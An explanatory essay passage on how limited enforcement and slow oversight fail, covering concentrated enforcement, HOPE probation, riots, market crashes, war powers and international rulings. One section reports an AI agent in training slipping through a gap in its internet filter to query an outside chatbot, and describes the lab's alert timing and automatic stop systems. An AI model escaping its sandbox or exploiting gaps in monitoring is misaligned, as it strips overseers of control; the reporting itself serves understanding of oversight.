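Hiring inspectors costs money, and raising penalties has diminishing returns. In 2009 Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed that an enforcer may not need to do either. Kleiman explained how in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, using the example of two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one of them per round. Al chooses first. If he breaks the rule, Bob is better off breaking it too, because a 50% chance of a $15 penalty costs him only $7.50 on average. Al foresees this, so both break the rule.

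Now suppose the authorities announce that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al then obeys, and because Bob would be certain to be punished if he alone offended, he obeys too. The authorities no longer have to punish anyone, even though their capacity to punish has not increased.

Inspectors could do the same with the 100 people by numbering them and always punishing the ten violators with the lowest numbers. The first ten stop because they are certain to be punished if they don't. Numbers 11 to 20 are then the lowest-numbered violators, so they stop too, and so on through the list. Kleiman and Kilmer called this dynamic concentration. If everybody reasons perfectly, even one sanction per round is enough, since nobody wants to be the violator with the lowest number.

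Real people have to notice a pattern of enforcement before it can deter them. Kleiman imagined a car park full of illegally parked cars, where the attendant starts with the front row every day and puts up a sign saying so. Drivers who believe the sign pay for a legal space, and the attendant can then move on to the next rows. Kleiman also warned against bluffing. An attendant who can ticket only 10% of the cars but threatens to ticket them all teaches drivers to ignore the next sign. If he can ticket 70%, the threat may come true if it scares off the other 30%.

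Concentrating punishment is less effective against people who are organised. In the example with 100 people, each of the first ten loses 30 by cheating, while each of the other 90 gains 10. If they all cheat together, the 90 can compensate the ten for their combined loss of 300 and still have 600 left. Many gangs similarly support the families of imprisoned members.

Police in Boston responded to this problem in 1996 by threatening gangs as groups. They told gang members in person that if one of them killed somebody, the police would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could find. Youth homicides fell by about 60%, although homicide was also falling in many other American cities. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of similar programmes, identifies the direct delivery of the threat as a key element. The threat also gives gang members a reason to restrain each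 other, providing control that the police could not provide alone.

Whoever decides the order of punishment has considerable power. Punishing parking violators row by row is harmless, but a government could punish its critics first and truthfully say that each of them had broken the law. This is easier when more people break the rule.

### Predicting crime waves

The table doesn't show which of the two outcomes people will reach if they have no history to go on. In *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, Baker and Miceli (2024) start from the problem that a threat to punish isn't credible if the enforcer lacks the resources to carry it out, then compare several ways of predicting what people will do. One is to assume that they settle on the outcome that is best for them, which in the example is everyone cheating.

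Another approach is to ask what someone would do if he had no idea how many of the other 99 people would cheat. If he considers every number equally likely, his average risk of punishment is about 33% with ten sanctions a round, so he obeys. With six, the risk is about 22%, so he cheats. A capacity well below 25 sanctions a round may therefore be enough to keep order among people who are unsure of each other, though not to restore it after everyone has started cheating.

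A sudden crime wave may have a cause other than offenders overwhelming the police. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (McMillon, Simon and Morenoff, 2014) treats crime as something people pick up from each other, like a disease, and its models also have tipping points between low and high crime. A few weeks of extra policing might end a wave that depends on there being too many offenders to punish, but might do little about one that depends on habits people have already picked up.

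Extra capacity can even make crime worse. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models an authority that can investigate only one person in each group and picks whoever seems to have behaved worst. Suppose a minor offence gains the offender 34 and carries a penalty of 20, a serious one gains 68 and carries a penalty of 40, and the authority can nearly always tell who committed the worst offence.

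When there are ten people per investigator and all of them commit a minor offence, each has a one-in-ten chance of punishment and comes out 32 ahead on average. Anyone who alone commits the serious offence is almost certain to lose 40 and comes out about 28 ahead, so everyone sticks to the minor one. With only two people per investigator, the chance of punishment for the minor offence rises to one in two, and each person comes out 24 ahead on average. The serious offence still brings about 28, so both people switch to it.

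The extra investigators made the minor offence riskier but not the serious one, because anyone who committed the serious offence stood out and was already almost certain to be punished. This happens only when the gains from offending are too large for the penalties to deter people. Bond and Hagerty found that extra capacity also makes it more likely that nobody offends at all. They thought an authority with spare money should often spend it on finding out whom to investigate, which doesn't make the minor offence relatively riskier in their model.

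They also found that during a crime wave it helps to punish minor offences more lightly than serious ones. An offender then has a reason to commit a slightly less serious offence than the others. When he does, the authority is more likely to investigate the others, which gives them a reason to commit less serious offences too.

### Hawaii's probation experiment

The best-known trial of concentrated enforcement was in probation, which lets offenders stay out of prison if they follow certain rules, such as not taking drugs. According to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009), American probation officers lacked the capacity to detect violations reliably, and reporting one could take hours. Courts responded rarely and slowly, but the penalty could be months or years in prison.

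In October 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, started a programme called HOPE (Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). A judge first warned probationers in open court that every violation would bring a penalty, typically a few days in jail. Probationers took about six random drug tests a month instead of one scheduled test. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, and judges held most hearings within 72 hours.

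HOPE started with 35 people and took four years to reach 1,500. It had to grow slowly, because the courts could punish every violation only if most people already in the programme were following its rules.

The first randomised trial, in Hawaii, had spectacular results. HOPE probationers also received sentences averaging 138 days, against 267 for those on ordinary probation, according to the National Institute of Justice. By 2015, 28 states were using HOPE or something like it. Then a larger trial tested the programme in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, compares the two:

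| | Hawaii | Four other states |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 503 | 1,504 |
| Follow-up | 12 months | 21 months |
| Rearrested, HOPE v ordinary probation | 21% v 47% | 40% v 44% |
| Probation revoked, HOPE v ordinary probation | 7% v 15% | 26% v 22% |

*Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) reports that assessors rated the four sites' implementation of the programme as very good to excellent, which rules out poor implementation as the reason the trial found little difference. *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (2016) reports that a similar trial with 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware also found little difference.

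Supporters of the approach had other explanations. Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* objects that the four sites imposed jail terms averaging more than ten days, while Hawaii by then usually imposed two, and that some probationers had far too many rules to remember. The researchers also started measuring on the first day, before probationers had reason to believe the threats.

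The last objection is reasonable, because credibility takes time to build. But Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* and found only a small effect on reoffending. The effect was weak or absent however the programmes varied.

HOPE may have failed to reduce arrests because it made punishment certain only for what officers tested for. In the Hawaii pilot, positive drug tests fell by more than 80% within three months. But a probationer who gave up drugs to avoid jail was no more likely than before to be imprisoned for burglary, so he had no new reason to stop stealing unless he had been stealing to pay for drugs.

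None of these trials tested the tipping point. They compared people on HOPE with people on ordinary probation, whereas swamping is about how much one person's offences protect everyone else from punishment. A proper test would compare whole districts, some with enough capacity to punish every violation and some without.

### Riots and unpaid taxes

Kleiman called safety in numbers the logic of a riot, and Epstein (2002) built a computer model of civil violence on the same idea. If there are ten police officers on a street, the first person to throw a rock faces all ten alone. Someone who joins 29 others faces one officer for every three rioters, so a person who would never start a riot may be willing to join one.

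On 6 August 2011, two days after police shot dead Mark Duggan in north London, a protest there turned into a riot, and looting spread across the city. On the third night about 6,000 officers were on duty, and many could only watch. The next night there were 16,000, and London was mostly quiet, though other English cities were not. Many of the rioters researchers later interviewed said the normal rules had seemed to be suspended. Even more talked about anger at the police, so safety in numbers explains who joined in better than why the riots began.

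The rioters' numbers protected them only briefly. Detectives spent months going through video recordings, and within a year more than 3,000 people had appeared in court. An official panel estimated that 13,000 to 15,000 people took part, so a rioter's chance of ending up in court was a little over one in five. The police were outnumbered for a few nights, but the recordings let them pursue offenders one at a time afterward, so being outnumbered matters much less when punishment can be delayed.

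Sometimes the enforcer can't wait, because the violations don't stop. In 1990 the British government introduced a poll tax in England and Wales, which charged a duke and his gardener the same amount. Millions of people didn't pay, and the courts struggled to get through the cases. In 1991 the government announced that it would replace the tax. Enforcement swamping is therefore one way the governed are stronger than their rulers, as Hume said they always are. Removing every possibility of it would also remove a check on bad laws.

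### Don't most people obey anyway?

Very few Londoners looted anything in August 2011, even among those who could easily have got away with it. Tyler (2025), a social psychologist, argues that other ways of getting people to follow rules work at least as well as deterrence and cost less. Their effects also differ between countries. In *What Deters Crime?*, a survey of how likely people thought they were to break the law, legal penalties had more effect in China and less in Colombia, while people's own consciences had more effect in Germany and less in the United States. People may behave differently from their survey answers once looting has begun.

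This objection is right about most people, but swamping still matters. If 70 of the 100 people in the example would never cheat, the other 30 can't reach the tipping point of 40, so ten sanctions a round deter them all. The honest majority makes the threat of punishment credible to everyone else. But if half of the 70 lose patience with seeing others get away with cheating, 65 people are willing to cheat, and the same inspectors may no longer be enough.

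An honest majority gives less protection if one person can commit a very large number of violations, as someone directing many AI agents could. Even if 70 out of 100 people follow a rule, one of the other 30 could break it a thousand times a day.

### Japan's autumn of data breaches

In Japan, companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. Reports rose from about 10 a day in September to about 52 a day in October. A staff that could properly investigate ten a day would have covered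 nearly all of September's reports but fewer than one in five of October's.

Nippon.com attributes many of the attacks to people using AI tools, which are very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The number of reports overstates the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can affect several client companies. This was still a problem in December, when Nippon.com published *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). However, Xinhua notes that the figures leave out banks and telecommunications firms.

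A lower risk of punishment probably does not explain the increase in hackers. Many of them work from other countries and ran little risk to begin with. AI made hacking easier, so more attacks were worth making at the same low risk. The commission's overload matters more for the companies, which have to protect the data and can face penalties if they don't. With so many reports to deal with, the commission is less likely to examine any one closely.

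Companies probably also fear less for their reputations, because a customer who leaves one company over a leak has nowhere better to go if every company is leaking. On 28 October, Sony Life, the discount chain Don Quijote, the games publisher Bandai Namco and Kyushu University all said that personal data might have leaked. The airline ANA and the owner of Muji said the same two days later.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reports that Japan's ruling party was already talking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" on 12 October. At the end of the month the government promised a package of emergency measures. Concentrating enforcement on a few targets might help, even though most of the attackers are out of reach. Since one break-in at a cloud provider can expose many other companies, regulators with limited staff could inspect the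 largest providers first and tell the next ones on the list when to expect an inspection.

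## What happens when an agent acts faster than its overseers can respond?

London's police went on arresting looters for months after the riots of August 2011, but by then they couldn't save any of the shops that had burned down. Oversight prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone.

An overseer who takes longer than that can only punish the offender or repair some of the damage.

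Suppose a thief breaks into a company's bank account and sends $500,000 abroad, where he can withdraw it 45 minutes later. The bank's software flags the payment after 20 minutes. An employee takes another 30 minutes to decide it is fraud, and then 10 minutes to get the foreign bank to freeze the money. The freeze comes after 60 minutes, 15 minutes too late, even though the bank is far stronger than the thief and knows exactly what he did.

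A button that freezes the money instantly would save her only 10 minutes, which isn't enough. If the software froze every payment it flagged and left her to investigate afterwards, the money would be safe after 30 minutes. Or the bank could hold all foreign payments for two hours, which would give her plenty of time at her old pace but would also delay every honest customer.

### The Flash Crash

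On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff from the US share and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), worked out what had happened.

They found that at 2:32 p.m. a fund manager had started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth with one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

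By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. A person could not have noticed the problem and ordered a pause that quickly.

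Many individual shares kept falling because they traded on several exchanges at once. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders then went to exchanges that hadn't slowed. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares sold for one cent each. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, but investors who had sold at half price got nothing back.

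According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the CFTC and SEC staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main findings on 30 September. Neither set of findings mentioned Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London and on 6 May had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors charged him in 2015. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

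### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the summer of 2012 it was updating the software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. On 1 August that server started running code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old code did not track whether Knight had already bought or sold the shares its customers wanted, so it kept sending orders.

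The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how Knight's system sent out more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while handling only 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff thought the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running the old code too.

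Knight Capital's employees had every reason to stop the losses, full access to the system, and the authority to shut it down. They still took 45 minutes because they didn't know what was wrong, and they spent most of that time trying to find out. A speed gap can therefore defeat overseers who have no other disadvantage.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second.

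The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, this was the first case under the market access rule, which requires firms to check orders automatically for duplicates, mistakes and orders over limits the firm has set in advance, before they reach an exchange. The SEC adopted the rule after the Flash Crash, and it was already in force when Knight made its mistake.

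### How well have the new safeguards worked?

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, American exchanges agreed to pause trading in a large company's shares everywhere for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses didn't apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when Knight was already losing millions, and most of the shares it was trading never moved that far.

Since 2013 the exchanges have used price bands instead. For a large company's shares, nobody can normally trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting trading across the whole market from a 10% fall to a 7% fall. On 6 May 2010 the market had fallen about 9% at its worst, just short of the old threshold.

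The whole-market pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. A review by the exchanges concluded that the pause had worked as intended, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day of trading, prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour. The two thresholds were so close together that the pause itself gave investors a reason to sell before the market closed for the day. They rushed to do so when trading resumed, and the market closed within about a minute. The regulator dropped the system that night.

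Price bands have caused trouble too. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they owned were worth, partly because traders couldn't value a fund while shares it owned were paused. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the bands let some shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at about $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

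Pre-trade checks sometimes stop only part of a mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up showed him 711 warnings, but he could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and he dismissed it. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the rest through to a program that sold in stages. By the time he cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and prices had fallen sharply in several European countries. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

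These safeguards have probably done more good than harm in American markets. But they are unusually easy to use in markets, because a computer can compare a price with a threshold almost instantly and most investors lose little by waiting five minutes.

### Wars that start before Congress votes

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the president commands the armed forces and can start bombing another country within hours. In 1973, after the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. He can take another 30 days if he needs them to withdraw safely. Congress had accepted that it would usually respond late, so it tried to make withdrawal the default if it didn't act.

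President Clinton joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March 1999. The House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to approve the air war, and the same day refused both to declare war and to order a withdrawal. The bombing lasted 78 days. Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had approved the war by funding it, although under the War Powers Resolution a spending law counts as approval only if it specifically grants it. Some members of Congress sued, but two days before the bombing ended a judge ruled that they had no right to bring the case.

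Barack Obama's administration didn't stop its 2011 operation in Libya after 60 days either. It argued that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities", because the United States was mainly supporting its allies, had no troops on the ground and had suffered no casualties. American aircraft were still bombing Libya at the time. The House voted against both approving the operation and cutting off its funding, and the operation lasted seven months in total.

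The 60-day clock ran out again in 2026, during the war with Iran. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that on 1 May President Trump claimed the deadline didn't apply because hostilities had "terminated", but made clear to Congress that the war might be far from over. On 13 July his administration notified Congress of renewed military action (Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026)). If a lull in the fighting stops the clock and a new attack restarts it, a president can keep fighting without Congress's approval by pausing before each deadline.

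Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argued in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that Trump was defying Congress and that Congress needed to act more firmly. On 23 July, the House voted to direct him to end the war, with four Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*). The Senate narrowly rejected a similar measure in September (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*) and voted down another in November (Newsroom America).

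Speed matters in decisions about war mainly because it changes who needs the votes. A president who has to ask Congress before starting a war needs a majority in both chambers. Once he has started one, he can veto a law that would end it, and overriding him takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. He can continue with the support of only 34 senators. Either chamber could refuse to pay for the war, but members don't like to vote against money for soldiers who are already fighting.

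Congress had weeks to decide about Kosovo and months to decide about Libya but didn't, so the president's speed can't fully explain its inaction. But because each president had already acted, Congress's indecision helped him.

### Planes already in the air

Courts can sometimes act within hours, but even that may be too slow. On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang, and said a 1798 law allowed it to do so without hearings. Lawyers for some of the men had sued that morning. Judge James Boasberg opened a hearing in Washington at 5 p.m., then adjourned so that the government's lawyer could find out whether any flights were about to leave. Two planes took off from Texas during the break.

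At about 6:45 Boasberg told the government to turn back any planes in the air. The planes flew on to El Salvador, which put the men on board in a maximum-security prison. Nayib Bukele, El Salvador's president, posted a headline about the ruling the next morning with the comment "Oopsie... Too late". The government later argued that the judge's spoken order didn't bind it and that the planes had already left American territory. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but an appeals panel threw out that finding in August. The Venezuelans had gone home in a prisoner exchange in July, after four months in prison.

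The Supreme Court moved faster the next time. Just before 1 a.m. on 19 April 2025, it ordered the government not to deport another group of Venezuelans, whom officials had given about a day's notice. One reason, the justices explained in May, was that the government had said in another case that it couldn't bring back a man it had deported to El Salvador by mistake, which made the risk to these detainees especially serious. Judges are often readier to intervene before hearing the full case if they couldn't undo the harm later.

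Courts are more willing to let a disputed action continue when the harm is financial. Trump imposed tariffs in 2025 under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. A trade court ruled against them that May, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals. By the time the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026, importers had paid more than $130 billion. A refund can make up for most of an importer's loss, but not for the closure of a business in the meantime or the higher prices customers paid. Trump announced a new tariff under a different law on the day of the ruling.

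### Hamilton's case for speed

Supporters of a strong presidency often cite *Federalist 70* (1788), in which Alexander Hamilton argued that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. He thought that speed was usually harmful in a legislature, where disagreement makes people think harder and protects minorities, but that a country needs it to deal with foreign attacks. A nuclear missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, which is too little time for Congress to meet.

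Hamilton also thought that one person is easier to hold responsible than a committee whose members can blame each other. That is a good reason to have a single president. But clear responsibility helps the public punish him after he acts, for example by voting him out, and doesn't help anyone stop him.

American courts accept that a president may sometimes act first. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld the blockade of Southern ports that Abraham Lincoln had ordered before Congress met. But the courts don't accept that an emergency gives him powers he doesn't otherwise have. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Truman returned the mills the same day, and the strike that followed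 lasted 53 days.

Justice Louis Brandeis had written in an earlier dissent that the purpose of separating powers was "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". This is a good answer to Hamilton in the case of the deportation flights, because the men were already in custody and would still have been there the next day, but not in the case of the missile, where waiting would be disastrous.

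### The price of keeping up

If an agent needs approval before it acts, its speed no longer matters, because the overseer has already decided. But everybody then has to wait, including people who want to do something harmless or urgent. An overseer in a hurry may also approve too much. Within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible. More than twenty years later, presidents were still relying on that law to fight groups that didn't exist in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia. Prior approval also helps little if the overseer doesn't know enough to judge the request, as is the case with the legislators who oversee intelligence agencies.

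Making actions reversible gives the overseer more time. Stock exchanges can cancel trades partly because buyers and sellers don't swap money and shares until later. But cancellation hurts the people who were willing to buy during a crash, and fear of it may keep them away when buyers are needed most. Some actions, such as killing someone, can't be made reversible.

Slowing the whole system down also gives overseers time, but only if the delay is long enough for them to use. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. That prevents fast traders from exploiting slightly outdated prices, but it's too short to help a human supervisor. A delay long enough for her to read each order would make most modern trading impossible, and if only one exchange imposed it, traders would go elsewhere.

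An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a person to decide, but it also stops many harmless actions. Suppose one foreign payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software freezes 99% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million payments, it will freeze 99 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so a frozen payment has only about a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses both human decisions and automatic stops to control AI models during development. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Under the paper's rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

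On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

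In November OpenAI announced that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). According to OpenAI's description of the system, *Control Room*, the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. If staff had used it in September as soon as they acknowledged the alert, they would have stopped the agent less than 16 minutes after its first question, instead of more than two and a half hours. Noticing the problem would have taken almost all of that time. A response time of 16 minutes is probably fast enough for an agent that is asking a chatbot questions, but much too slow for one that is deleting a hospital's records.

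OpenAI has also tried to shorten the rest of the process. Its monitoring now stops a job without waiting for a person if it detects the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it used about 20% as much as the work being monitored. The central system also stops all model output if it breaks down, so a fault in it could interrupt research across the company. Restarting after a stop is also risky. In one incident, a circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to OpenAI's models, and changes piled up during the pause. When the breaker was released, the changes all took effect at once, and OpenAI needed about 30 minutes to restore normal service.

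## Do powerful states obey rules that nobody can force on them?

A villager four times as strong as his neighbours would be exceptional, but some states are thousands of times as powerful as others. In 2018 Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, told the UN General Assembly that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than his country's (WIC News, *Browne*, 2018). Relations between states are therefore a good test of the strong thesis, which holds that nobody can rely on a party that others can't restrain. Small countries often sign treaties with large ones, though they have no good reason to if the thesis is true.

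In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explained why states can't simply copy domestic courts and police. Within a country, people who support the rules can normally overpower those who break them. Because states are so unequal, he wrote, there can be "no standing assurance" that the supporters of order are the stronger side, so punishing an aggressor may involve "fearful risks". He also thought that states need sanctions less than people do, because a war, unlike a murder, can't be hidden, other countries may join in, and even the strongest attacker can't be sure how it will end.

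*H.L.A. Hart on International Law* (Lesser, 2014) explains that Hart still held that international law is law. He compared it to the rules of a simple society with no legislature or courts, much like a foraging band. States traditionally enforced international law through self-help, meaning that each acted to protect its own rights, which works well for a state strong enough to do so (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of International Law*).

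### Nicaragua v. United States

In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours as part of a campaign against its left-wing Sandinista government. It had also trained and armed the contra rebels. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from the court's jurisdiction. The judges decided they could hear the case anyway, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings.

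On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The court rejected, by 12 votes to 3, the US argument that it was helping to defend El Salvador. It also ruled that the United States had a duty to stop its unlawful acts at once and to pay for the injury it had caused.

Under the UN Charter, a country that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States has a veto there. It used the veto that July and again in October, when it blocked a draft that demanded "full and immediate compliance" (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). The same month, Reagan signed a law giving the contras another $100 million.

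Nicaragua submitted its claim for reparation in 1988, and the United States still refused to take part. In 1990 voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that wanted American aid. That government dropped the case in September 1991, and the United States never paid.

The United States had some reasonable arguments. The jurisdiction question was difficult, and the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, argued in a long dissent that Nicaragua had acted first by arming rebels in El Salvador. But a court can't restrain a defendant that can decide for itself whether the court has jurisdiction.

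Congress restrained the Reagan administration more than the ICJ did. The Senate voted 84 to 12 in April 1984 to condemn the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, and that autumn Congress cut off military aid to the contras for two years. The administration openly defied the ICJ, but Reagan's staff had to evade the aid ban in secret.

### Antigua's right to copy American films

Antigua and Barbuda has about 100,000 people. By the late 1990s it had a thriving online betting industry with many American customers. American law banned this kind of betting, and prosecutors pursued the foreign firms. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the United States had promised to open its market in recreational services.

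The United States replied that it had never meant its promise to cover gambling, and that its bans protected public morals. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the promise did cover gambling. It accepted that a country may ban betting on moral grounds. But another American law seemed to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races, and the United States hadn't shown that it treated foreign firms the same way. The United States could have complied by letting Antiguan firms take such bets or by stopping American firms from taking them. In March 2007 a WTO panel found that it had failed to comply.

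The WTO can't fine anyone. As a last resort, it lets the winner of a dispute withdraw trade benefits from the loser, up to the value of what the winner is losing. After winning its gambling dispute with the United States, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, while the United States suggested $500,000 (Education International, *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute*, 2008). In December 2007 an arbitrator set the amount at $21 million a year, which the American economy then produced about every 46 seconds.

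Antigua had trouble finding an effective way to retaliate. The winner of a WTO dispute is supposed to retaliate first in the sector where it was wronged, but Antigua's imports of services from the whole world came to only $208 million in 2005, and keeping American firms out would have hurt Antiguan customers more than the firms. The WTO's *United States* (2007), the decision that set the award, records Antigua's argument that retaliating this way would mainly damage "the already limited entertainment options available to Antiguan citizens". The arbitrator let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead.

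This is probably the best weapon a small country has, since a film costs almost nothing to copy. But Wohl (2009) warned in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, written for the US International Trade Commission, that such a scheme could be difficult and costly to run. Antigua would have to put a value on the copies to stay within its limit, and other countries could still stop them at their borders.

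On 28 January 2013, the WTO gave Antigua final permission to impose sanctions on the United States in their gambling dispute (Raja, *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*). American officials warned that "government-authorized piracy" would hurt the chances of a settlement and scare off foreign investors.

Antigua has made almost no use of its right. It sought a settlement but had received nothing by January 2025, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). In 2018 the American ambassador to the WTO blamed Antigua's "extreme demands" and pointed out that the rules don't provide for cash payments. Antigua's ambassador in Washington said that no American offer reached even 1% of the damage. Lionel Hurst, the prime minister's chief of staff, expected a settlement to take "another generation almost".

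In August 2026 Amsterdam News put the total at nearly $400 million, or 19 years at $21 million a year, although the WTO had granted Antigua a right to retaliate rather than a debt. By then the United States had also restricted visas for Antiguans and demanded refundable bonds of up to $20,000 from applicants. It was also pressing Antigua to accept up to 120 deportees from other countries, and Browne linked the visa measures to that request. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the US trade office's page on the dispute, lists its status as "Pending".

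### Most rules, most of the time

Nicaragua and Antigua are famous partly because cases like theirs are unusual. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all nations keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Postal services deliver each other's letters, navies let foreign merchant ships pass, and police don't arrest ambassadors.

Trade disputes give a rough measure of how often states comply. The GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, had even less power to punish. A losing country could block the ruling, and in more than 40 years the members authorised retaliation only once, for the Netherlands against the United States, and the Dutch never used it. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) examined all 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989 and found that in nearly nine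 out of ten valid complaints, the complaining country got at least part of what it wanted. The WTO has claimed a similar rate of compliance with its own rulings.

Powerful WTO members still change their rules after losing disputes. In April 2026 the EU amended a regulation to comply with a ruling that Indonesia had won, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026). Indonesia had already asked for permission to retaliate, and it didn't withdraw the request.

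High compliance rates can hide incomplete compliance, however. In 2001, Japan won a case about American duties on steel. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials report that they have complied with the part of the ruling on how they calculate the duties but are still filing status reports on the rest. A study that counts partial compliance as success would probably count this case.

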